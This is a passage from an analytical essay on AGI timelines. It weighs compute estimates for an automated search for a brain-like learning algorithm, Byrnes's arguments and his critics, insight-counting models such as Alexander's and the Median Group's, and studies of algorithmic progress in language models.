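| 1,000 restarts | 10²⁷ | 50 times | $0.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 restarts | 10³⁰ | 50,000 times | $700 billion |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ times | $7 × 10²² |

One of the largest published estimates for a single model is Epoch's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. A thousand restarts would take twice as much computation, which a leading company could afford. A million restarts would take 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. By Crox's figures, the computation used in the largest training runs is growing 3.6-fold a year. If that continued, a single run would reach 10³⁰ FLOP about six years after Grok 4, though it isn't clear that chip factories and power stations could keep up. With Cotra's factor of 1,000 for inefficiency, even a thousand restarts would take 10³⁰ FLOP.

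Judging by earlier searches, a thousand candidates would be far too few. Chalmers tested up to 40,000 in a tiny search, and AutoML-Zero could test around four trillion. Running four trillion candidates for one lifetime each would take 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP. If every candidate needs a full childhood and the search starts from scratch, the fourth premise is false for the foreseeable future.

### Cheaper trials and what they miss

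Engineers would try to avoid simulating a full childhood in every trial, most simply by stopping each trial early. If every candidate learned for one simulated day instead of 30 years, a million trials would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or four to five times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the candidates were also a thousandth of the size of a brain, the total would fall to less than 1% of GPT-4's training compute.

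The second search is affordable today, but it would work only if a small learner's first day were a good guide to what a large one can do after 30 years. One-day trials would miss an algorithm whose advantage comes from building new concepts on old ones, because the concepts would not have time to accumulate. Testing small learners could also miss the right algorithm, since apes may already have it but have brains too small to show it.

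There is some evidence that small trials can be informative. DiscoRL's rules, for example, kept working in agents much larger than any in the search. Byrnes also cites GPT-3, believing that OpenAI chose its settings by extrapolating from smaller models and then trained the full-sized one only once. He expects an algorithm like the brain's to need only one or two full-length runs along with many smaller studies. But OpenAI already knew which algorithm it was scaling up. Choosing among unknown algorithms is harder, because the one that does best at a small scale may not do best at a large one.

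A search can also use less compute by proposing better candidates. In Goldie and colleagues' experiments, a language model needed to propose only tens of candidates. Fifty full lifetimes would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about two and a half times as much as training GPT-4. But the proposals may stay close to published work. If the human algorithm differs greatly from anything in the literature, a search guided by the literature could do worse than an unguided one, because it would keep testing the wrong kinds of algorithms.

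Finally, engineers could pass what one version has learned on to the next, so that each new version wouldn't have to learn everything from scratch. Byrnes considers this reasonable, but he points out that people would first have to design the format in which the system stores its knowledge. That decision would settle a large part of how the system works, so the search would no longer be doing most of the design. A commenter asked why a search couldn't copy pieces of a trained brain into its offspring. Byrnes replied that if nobody knows which parts are knowledge and which are the learning algorithm, a change meant to improve one could easily alter the other.

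### Byrnes's case for human design

Byrnes thinks people will find the algorithm because it is simple. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he says automated design works best when a program takes little compute to run, so that a search can test it millions of times, and is too complicated for people to write. A program that recognises trucks in photographs meets both conditions because it can process thousands of pictures a second, and nobody could write down every shape and colour a truck might have.

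He thinks learning algorithms are the opposite, because they can take weeks to run on a supercomputer but rest on a few general principles. If he is right, the second premise counts against the third and fourth, because people could find a simple algorithm without a search.

But a short idea isn't always obvious, and an automated search could find it before people do. Byrnes's claim about cost therefore matters more than his claim about simplicity.

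He expects an early version of an AGI algorithm to need at least weeks or months to build up an understanding of the world, and wouldn't be surprised if it took more than a year. A search would then get very little information. Suppose each trial takes a month and shows only which of two versions learned better. That is one bit a month, or 120 bits in ten years. Testing 1,000 versions at once and keeping the best would provide about ten bits a month, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Ten years of this would provide about 1,200 bits and use 120,000 lifetimes, or 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

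This could be enough to choose the settings of an algorithm that people had already designed, but it is much less likely to be enough to invent one. Byrnes adds that no programmer would wait months for a score and then let an automatic rule make the next small change. A programmer would look at what went wrong, form a hypothesis and run a smaller test. She would learn far more from a failed run this way than from a single score, and this may be the best reason to expect people to beat a simple evolutionary search.

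The calculation doesn't apply to searches like DiscoRL's, whose meta-gradients carry far more information than a single score. But such a search still relies on rewards that arrive soon enough to be linked to a change in the rule, so it might not find a change that helps only after years of study.

Byrnes also worries that a neural network would run a discovered algorithm very inefficiently. For example, if the algorithm needs to sort a list, the search may build a sorting routine out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip could compare the numbers directly. Christiano estimates that the inefficiency would be much smaller. His argument starts from the fact that a circuit built to run either of two algorithms needs at most about twice the resources of a circuit for one, because it can contain a circuit for each.

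### What the critics said

One commenter called Byrnes's post "pretty strawmanish" and said it ignored AutoML-Zero, Clune's programme and the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that methods which exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Byrnes replied that Sutton was arguing against writing facts about the world into a program, such as the value of a queen in chess, and that all of Sutton's successful examples were learning algorithms that people had written. He also calculated that the best formula from Co-Reyes and colleagues' search contained at most 104 bits, about what he would expect from an outer loop.

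Christiano doubted the comparison with flying machines because machine learning, unlike aircraft design, already depends on enormous automated searches. He wrote that the trained networks have improved hugely while the programs that train them have changed very little, so we shouldn't be surprised if the next advance also comes from a search. Byrnes conceded that "outside views only go so far", but noted that people had made important changes to the training programs too, including the transformer.

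Christiano agreed with part of the criticism. He wrote that meta-learning's weak progress was a modest reason to expect fully automated discovery to take longer. He described the change as going from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10³³ with foreseeable algorithms, which he distinguished from concluding "it's not going to happen". In simulated lifetimes, the change is from ten thousand to a billion.

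Effective compute would take about five years to grow by a factor of 100,000 at the 10.7-fold yearly rate that Alexander reports, and about nine years at the 3.6-fold rate that Cotra and Davidson expected. The factor would add that many years to the wait only if improvements in training language models also made searches for learning algorithms more efficient, which nobody has shown. Christiano didn't explain how he arrived at either of his estimates, so they are best read as a measure of how much his opinion had changed.

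A reader of Byrnes's draft expected training to eventually shape how a network changes its own weights, just as evolution shaped how brains learn. The reader thought engineers were supplying less and less of a system's structure. Byrnes replied that dividing something like the cortex into regions and connecting them might take hundreds or a few thousand bits, and that an automated search could provide some of those bits. He suspected they largely agreed and were using different names for the same thing.

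### When the researcher is a machine

Human design and automated search become even harder to separate if AI systems do the research. A system that reads the records of a failed run, works out what went wrong and rewrites the code is following what Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach. It is also running an automated search, since a computer proposes the candidates and keeps whatever works. His argument about bits wouldn't apply, because the system could learn as much from each trial as a human engineer.

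Another commenter suggested that the distinction was never sharp. He wanted Byrnes to add a row to his table for code that evolves over thousands of days, as researchers and companies copy the programs that work best. In that sense, the whole field of AI research is an outer loop. But we can still distinguish changes that someone proposes with a good idea of why they should help from changes made without one, such as random mutations.

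If an AI system discovered the algorithm by doing research, part of the four-premise argument would hold. AGI could arrive before any person understood how it worked, although the system that found the algorithm might be able to explain it afterwards. The main question would be whether AI systems become good enough at research to find the algorithm before people do, and it would no longer matter much whether a mindless search would tend to reach it.

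In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, had hardly begun to affect progress by 2026. Byrnes doubts that language models will discover the algorithm, because he thinks models with fixed weights can't keep building new concepts. He expects them to help researchers as programming libraries and search engines do, but never to become independent scientists. If models with fixed weights can in fact keep building new concepts, his forecast is probably wrong too.

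### Byrnes's dates

In 2025 Byrnes said that the next approach to AI, which he expects to resemble the brain's learning algorithm, would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he presented the range as little more than a guess. For the early end, he pointed out that going from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 took only five years. Researchers had to build data centres and train many new experts in that time, and a new approach could use what they built. For the late end, he noted that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, even though its proof might be short.

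Some commenters thought he had no good reason for the early end. One argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded. If those models stall, we are left with neuroscience, an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that training runs on the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become cheap, so researchers can now test many ideas they couldn't before. But this commenter didn't think falling prices and growing investment alone justified a probability above about 25% within ten years. Others objected to the late end because they found it hard to believe that language models could improve for another 25 years without becoming AGI.

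Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of further research would separate the new approach's first impressive results from superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which he reads as putting millions of person-years of research into crossing the same gap. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take two years at most.

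He reasons that language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, so they are useful long before they can learn like people. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games from scratch. Creating a program that could reach the level of a skilled human player this way was hard, but getting from there to far beyond human level took little extra work.

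An obvious objection is that weaker versions should come first. Engineers could make up for a poor algorithm with more memory, speed or copies, so the new approach would become useful gradually and other people would notice. Byrnes answers that progress would be slow only if some problem allowed impressive results but prevented superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. This answer is weak because engineers often discover such problems only when they reach them. Language models, for example, have needed a long series of small improvements. In 2026 Byrnes argued that this pattern results from their dependence on data and computation and wouldn't apply to a brain-like system, but nobody can test that claim until such a system exists.

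A model that doesn't assume a secret algorithm gives some support to the idea that the transition to AGI would be faster if training took less compute. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. If training AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, it gives about a 10% chance that this transition takes less than a year. If training takes 10³¹ FLOP, the chance is about 40%.

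### A brain on a gaming computer

Byrnes expects human-level AI to need the equivalent of about one consumer graphics card, even for training. He estimates that it would take less than a thousandth of the computation language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's computation would be 2 × 10²² FLOP, 50 times less than the lifetime anchor. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and train a system from scratch to adult ability in a couple of weeks.

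One commenter objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each takes one byte to store, the system needs 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times more than a gaming graphics card has. Byrnes has pointed out in another context that counting connections can greatly overstate what a brain stores, since a perfectly regular grid of connections would store nothing. To fit on the card, the useful information would still have to be thousands of times smaller than 100 terabytes, and there is no good measurement of it.

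His low estimate also weakens his case against automated search. At 2 × 10²² FLOP per candidate, a thousand restarts would take only as much compute as training GPT-4 once, and a million would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But if each round took two weeks and tested 1,000 candidates at once, selecting the best would provide only about 260 bits of information a year. That is much faster than monthly trials, but still slow unless the search also uses gradients or an AI system that can understand the search's failures.

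### Why a missing idea makes dates harder to predict

In a forecast like Cotra's, the date depends on when effective compute reaches the amount required. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the required amount changes the date by only about three years.

If AGI instead depends on a simple algorithm that runs on about 10²⁴ FLOP, computation stopped being the obstacle years ago. The algorithm could turn up next year or in 2050, and the growth of data centres would give little indication of which. More computation would still help, because it would let people and searches test more ideas, but there is no known number of tests after which somebody succeeds. (Some authors estimate the wait by treating insights as random events, an approach that belongs with the case for many separate insights.)

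Whether this makes AGI likely to come earlier or later depends on what else could produce it. If language models can also produce AGI, a simple core offers a second route, which can only bring the expected date forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who criticised Cotra's report, used this reasoning to argue that AGI would arrive well before the 2050s, because either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or somebody would discover a better one. If language models can't produce AGI, then it requires finding the core, which could happen long after current trends have run out. Being unsure which is true is therefore a reason to take both very early and very late dates more seriously.

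Trends in current systems can't remove this uncertainty. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used three methods in 2026 to predict when AI would be able to automate coding, and was encouraged that they gave similar dates. But all three methods rely on the progress of existing systems, so they could all be wrong in the same way if those systems lack something that general intelligence needs.

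So far, though, people who extrapolated trends have done better than people who expected a sudden change of approach. Yudkowsky thought such a change would make Cotra's calculations obsolete, and Alexander finds that none had happened by 2026. He counts the arrival of models that reason at length before answering as a bend in the trend, too small to be the break Yudkowsky had in mind. This record is a good reason to trust extrapolation for the systems companies are already building, but a weaker reason to rule out a different kind of learner. If Byrnes is right that little work separates such a learner's first impressive results from superintelligence, there would be almost no trend to observe beforehand.

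## The view that many separate insights are needed

If AGI depends on thirty missing ideas rather than one, it should arrive later, and its date should be easier to estimate because quick and slow discoveries would partly cancel out. Many researchers believe that intelligence has many parts, but not all of them believe that building it takes many new ideas. This difference matters for the four-premise argument.

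### Parts, content and ideas

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. In his example, when a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent named Builder activates another named Add, which activates others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky thought that intelligence gets its power from the variety of such parts, and that it was a mistake to look for a single principle behind it.

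The economist Robin Hanson defended a related view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about algorithms to matter most, so that one project might pull far ahead of the others. Hanson thought that a mind's abilities come mainly from an enormous stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which many people build up a little at a time. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a database by hand since 1984. He sympathised with the view of its founder, Douglas Lenat, that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

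An insight is a new idea about how to build AI that further scaling of existing methods would not supply. Minsky's agents need not be insights, since one learning algorithm could produce thousands of them in a growing child. Hanson's content need not be either, because a language model learns millions of facts from its training text without anyone having a new idea for each. Keeping a large data centre busy takes many small engineering fixes, but these are not insights because competent people already know how to look for them. Only a need for many insights would cast serious doubt on the premise that the core algorithm is simple.

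Language models are a partial test of the 2008 debate. Much of their ability comes from content, as Hanson expected, but they learned that content through a general training procedure rather than from hand-entered facts like Cyc's. Hanson's argument is therefore a better reason to expect gradual progress than to expect a long list of missing ideas.

### Innate structure and missing abilities

Gary Marcus, one of the sceptics about a uniform cortex, comes closer to saying that many ideas are missing. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he lists ten things that a learner might need from the start, including causality, sets, and a way to represent objects. He also points out that AlphaZero's designers programmed it to look ahead through a tree of moves, rather than having it learn to do so.

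Marcus wants hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with programs that apply rules to variables. One of his long-standing examples is a simple network that he trained to copy binary numbers, all ending in 0. Given 1111, it tended to answer 1110, because no training example had required a 1 in the last place. A program with the rule "output = input" would have copied the number correctly without any examples. Current language models copy unfamiliar strings easily, so this is no longer a practical limit. Many of them also write and run ordinary programs, which makes them hybrids in a loose sense.

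His ten items might take ten insights, but one built-in bias could provide several of the items. Some might need no insight, if infants learn their core knowledge early instead of being born with it.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has a shorter list. His *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a design with six modules: perception, short-term memory, a model of the world, a cost module that measures how bad a situation is, an actor that proposes actions, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task at hand. His 2026 paper with Dupoux and Malik names only three missing abilities, all of which concern how a system manages its own learning.

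Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated similar gaps in 2026. One thought the lack of continual learning was the main obstacle to large effects on science and the economy, while another suspected that cost and practicality were holding continual learning back more than any technical limit. Some also discussed "hyperpolation", which means extending a pattern into a dimension that the existing data doesn't cover, as a really new theory might. A sceptical reader pointed out that people find this hard too, so the weakness alone is little help in judging whether current methods are enough.

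### Clune's two paths

*AI-GAs* has by far the longest list. In it, Clune names 58 possible building blocks and calls the list "very partial". In the usual approach, which he calls the manual path, researchers first discover the blocks, and somebody then combines them into one machine. Most papers introduce or refine a single block, and hardly anyone discusses how to combine them.

Clune thinks the second phase would be extraordinarily difficult. The blocks fit together in many ways, and a version that works well beside some blocks may fail beside others. If each of the 58 blocks had just two versions, there would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Engineers would also have to debug a machine with dozens or hundreds of interacting parts, many of them neural networks that nobody can interpret. The most ambitious attempts he knew of in 2019 had combined about six to thirteen blocks, and even those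 teams couldn't work out how much each block contributed. He adds that the scientific community rewards small teams that publish a few papers a year, while this job might need something like the Apollo programme.

His alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn as much as possible automatically. It rests on three research programmes that he calls pillars.

| Pillar | What the search would produce | Examples from Clune's list |
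|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning architectures | The layout of the network | Convolution, skip connections, writeable memory |
| Meta-learning the learning algorithms | The way the network changes with experience | Planning, curiosity, continual learning |
| Generating learning environments | The tasks, and the order in which an agent meets them | Self-play, curricula, language |

Clune could cite automated architecture searches that had beaten human designs on two standard image benchmarks. His confidence that this would continue looks less justified now, because the transformer, which people designed in 2017, has since become the standard architecture for language.

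Clune describes two ways to search for learning algorithms. One keeps gradient descent and looks for initial weights from which it can learn a new task quickly. The other trains a recurrent network until the activity inside it amounts to a learning algorithm, much as a language model learns from its prompt. Researchers also have to choose what he calls the network's materials. In one design, some neurons can turn learning up or down in other parts of the network, so that a new skill doesn't overwrite an old one. Clune and his collaborators used this idea in a system that learned 600 tasks in sequence.

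He considers environments the least understood pillar and probably the hardest. Self-play can produce superb Go players, but no amount of Go will lead an agent to write poetry or invent flying machines, so the search would have to invent new environments as well as new agents. He doubts that rewarding environments for producing general intelligence would work. Selecting bacteria by their scores on IQ tests would achieve nothing, since every bacterium would score zero. Even when a reward does respond to progress, the search can get stuck at a point where every small change lowers the reward.

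Clune's case for automation is partly historical. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them, and from around 2012 they let networks learn everything from the pixels. He expects the design of machine learning systems to shift from hand-coding to learning in the same way. He also argues that a search can easily use more computation as it becomes available, and that a small team can start one now without a complete list of parts. He holds this view with "high uncertainty" and expects the manual path to produce the more useful systems in the near to middle term.

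Clune's argument reduces the number of ideas people need, but not to zero. People would still have to make three difficult programmes work together, and he says the one on environments still needs many breakthroughs. He also expects different searches to produce different kinds of intelligence, including alien ones. This is nearly the opposite of the premise that searches converge on the human algorithm, so his case for searching gives little support to the rest of the four-premise argument.

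### How long it takes to find k insights

In a simple model, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks relative to the expected wait as the number of missing insights grows. Suppose insights arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, and researchers can't start on one until they have found the one before. The wait for k insights then has a mean of k/r years and a standard deviation of √k/r years. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√k of the mean, which is 100% for one insight and about 32% for ten.

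Researchers might instead look for all k at once and find each at rate r. With ten missing, the first discovery takes only 1/(10r) on average, because any of the ten would do. The next takes 1/(9r), and so on until the last, which takes 1/r. The mean is therefore

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / r

or about 2.9/r for ten insights. The last one alone accounts for about a third of the wait.

The table uses a rate of one insight every nine years, which was roughly the age of the transformer in 2026.

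| Insights needed | Mean wait | Standard deviation | Chance of finishing within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 years | 9 years | 67% |
| Three, in parallel | 16.5 years | 10.5 years | 30% |
| Three, in sequence | 27 years | 16 years | 10% |
| Ten, in parallel | 26 years | 11 years | 2% |
| Ten, in sequence | 90 years | 28 years | Less than one in a million |

A long list of required insights makes an early date very unlikely. It also raises the standard deviation in years, but by a smaller proportion than it raises the expected wait, so the date becomes more predictable only relative to the wait. Even that depends on knowing k and r. If the true rate could as easily be one insight every 18 years as one every 9, ten in sequence might take 180 years or 90, and a longer list would not average out this uncertainty.

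The parallel figures also hold only if ten searches together have ten times the research effort of one. If the field has a fixed number of researchers who move to the remaining problems as they solve others, discoveries continue at a total rate of r, and the mean wait is again k/r. Working in parallel shortens the wait only if it adds people or AI systems.

### The Median Group's model

The Median Group, a small research organisation, turned this kind of reasoning into a forecast in 2018. Its model assumes that AI advances by accumulating insights that improve its abilities without using more resources, according to documentation quoted in the post *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*.

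According to Epoch AI's summary, the group looked at historical discoveries at least as significant as long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 network design widely used for language before the transformer. It fitted a straight line to the number of such discoveries since 1945. The user then chooses a probability distribution for the fraction of necessary insights already found, and the model extends the line to estimate when people will have the rest.

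The model gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, and its median date for AGI is after the year 3000. When Epoch's staff compared five models, they gave this one 3% of their total weight and Cotra's 50%.

The straight line is one weak point, since discovery may slow as the easy insights run out or speed up as the field grows. The choice of distribution matters even more. The group's default, a Pareto distribution, allows a real chance that the total number of insights needed is ten or a hundred times the number found so far. The distant median comes largely from this assumption, which the history of AI doesn't rule out but does little to support.

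### Alexander's 25% within three years

Scott Alexander started from a similar point but reached a very different answer. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, he responds to people who say that AGI must be far away because language models can never become AGI. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs another shift as large as the transformer. He then applies Lindy's Law to the transformer, which was nine years old at the time. Under this rule of thumb, something that has lasted nine years will probably last about nine more. He puts the chance of a comparable shift within three years at 25%.

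His figure follows from a short calculation. Let a be the time since the last shift and T the whole interval between that shift and the next. Suppose that we are looking at the interval from a random moment within it, so that the fraction already past, a/T, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next shift comes within t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that the fraction already past is at least a/(a + t). Therefore

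P(arrival within t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

With a = 9, the chance is 3/12, or 25%, within three years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. For a shift as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a is 16 and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

The Median Group's forecast has almost the same mathematical form. If we set a to the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 and raise a/(a + t) to the power of 0.22 before subtracting it from 1, we get about 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, close to the figures that Epoch reports. Alexander's version uses a power of 1. When the time spent so far has doubled, his version gives a 50% chance of success and the Median Group's gives about 14%. The two models differ by a thousand years mainly because of that power and the choice of starting date, and historical data barely constrains either.

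The 25% estimate depends much more on which event it counts from than on the exact shape of the curve. If shifts arrive at a constant rate with a median wait of nine years, the chance reaches 25% after 3.7 years instead of three. But Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the reasoning methods of 2024, and counting from those would put the 25% point only eight months away. The list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Somebody using the formula in 1976 would also have given a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years, and it took 34. One long gap can't refute a forecast of 25%, but it shows that the wait can last decades if the advance doesn't come in the first three years.

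It is also doubtful that 2026 was a random moment. Alexander notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace, which should bring the next shift closer. But he thinks leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, which should delay it. If scaling stalls, he expects them to turn to proposals they already have and get past the problem after a few months of confusion. They could recover that quickly only if one of those proposals contained the missing idea.

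His strongest point, which Byrnes also makes, is that companies could quickly try a newly discovered method on a large model because they already have the computing power they lacked when the transformer appeared.

The main gap in Alexander's argument is that a shift as large as the transformer might not be the one that AGI needs. If AGI needs several shifts, the odds fall quickly. At a constant rate of one every nine years, the chance of at least one shift within three years is 28%, but the chance of at least two is 4% and of at least three is 0.5%. Alexander has a good reply to someone who thinks one large idea is missing, but his calculation doesn't answer someone who thinks ten are.

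### A few large steps or many small ones

The algorithms behind language models have improved steadily, which suggests that the progress came from many small discoveries. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, this comes to a 22,000-fold improvement.

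Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the improvement came from. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. If the individual reductions multiplied, the changes and the switch from an LSTM to a transformer would together have reduced computation by a factor of 21.7. The measured reduction was a factor of 7.9, because the improvements partly overlapped.

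So the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to 2023 computing budgets gave the following breakdown.

| Change | Saving in computation by 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
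| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The three factors multiply to about 3,400. On this account, one large step and one correction produced 88% of the measured progress, and much of the steady trend came from companies getting more benefit from the same idea because they spent more on computation.

This is good evidence against many equally important insights, but the numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. But the two large changes still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times that total, and the researchers suggest that better data or many small innovations could explain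 the gap. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and they cite an estimate that these are worth about a tenfold increase in training computation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the word "algorithmic" a bit of a misnomer, because the measured improvement includes better data as well as better algorithms. Byrnes separates the two in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026. He guesses that, apart from the transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved perhaps a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

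As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent program that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering tuned to particular chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. If his guesses are right, better data reduced the cost more than better learning algorithms did. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully chosen educational material.

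Byrnes says he wrote quickly and has no experience of training language models, and other researchers count algorithmic progress differently. A reader commenting on the first version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected to his treating some training methods as separate from efficiency. Rewarding a model for correct answers, for example, lets a small model match a much larger one without this training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models from 2023 to 2025 that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter replied that this result depends mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

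Byrnes's post compares two older views of machine learning. The first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that researchers working on a given approach soon get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The second is that every approach leaves room for a huge number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the record weakly favours the first view, which would support his expectation of a rapid transition if a new paradigm arrives.

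The same record suggests that a search relying on small experiments could miss that idea. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small tests, and that some might even do worse than the alternatives there. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the importance of such algorithms weak evidence against predicting future progress from past progress. If the human learning algorithm is one of them, people and automated searches could already have tried something close to it and discarded it.

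The number of insights in this history also depends on how we count them. Gundlach and colleagues treat the transformer as one step. Clune lists attention, skip connections and layer normalisation as separate building blocks, and the transformer uses all three. A few steps account for most of the progress, but one of them, the transformer, combined several earlier ideas. Clune says the manual path requires roughly this kind of combination. He compares the effort needed to the Apollo programme, but eight researchers produced the transformer.

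### Whether a short list reconciles the two views

LeCun's six modules and the three abilities in his paper with Dupoux and Malik are much closer to a simple core than to Clune's 58 blocks. If the core learning algorithm is a small group of cooperating learners with a few drives, people could reasonably say that AGI needs several insights, because each part might need a separate idea, and still call the finished design simple.

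The items on a short list may also have a common cause. A child keeps learning, chooses what to pay attention to and notices when she is confused. Each ability could require its own insight, or all three could come from a single learning algorithm that current systems lack. At an average of one insight every nine years, finding that algorithm would take nine years on average, compared with 27 for three discoveries in sequence. Clune's adjustable neurons are a small example of a shared solution, because a network that controls where it learns both adjusts how it learns and protects what it has already learned.

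However, today's lists may be short because researchers can name only the problems they have reached. Hardly anyone in 1990 could have predicted that language models would need a special method for handling long inputs. Clune asks how many essential building blocks nobody has invented yet, and counting the known gaps cannot answer that question. A system that learned continually might expose new weaknesses, just as fluent chatbots made the lack of continual learning more obvious.

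The length of the list also affects whether automated search or ordinary research is more likely to complete it. If only three parts are missing, Clune's reason for turning to automated search is much weaker, and ordinary research looks like a serious alternative. A long list would make automation more attractive, but the search would then have to find something much larger than the simple algorithm described in the four-premise argument.
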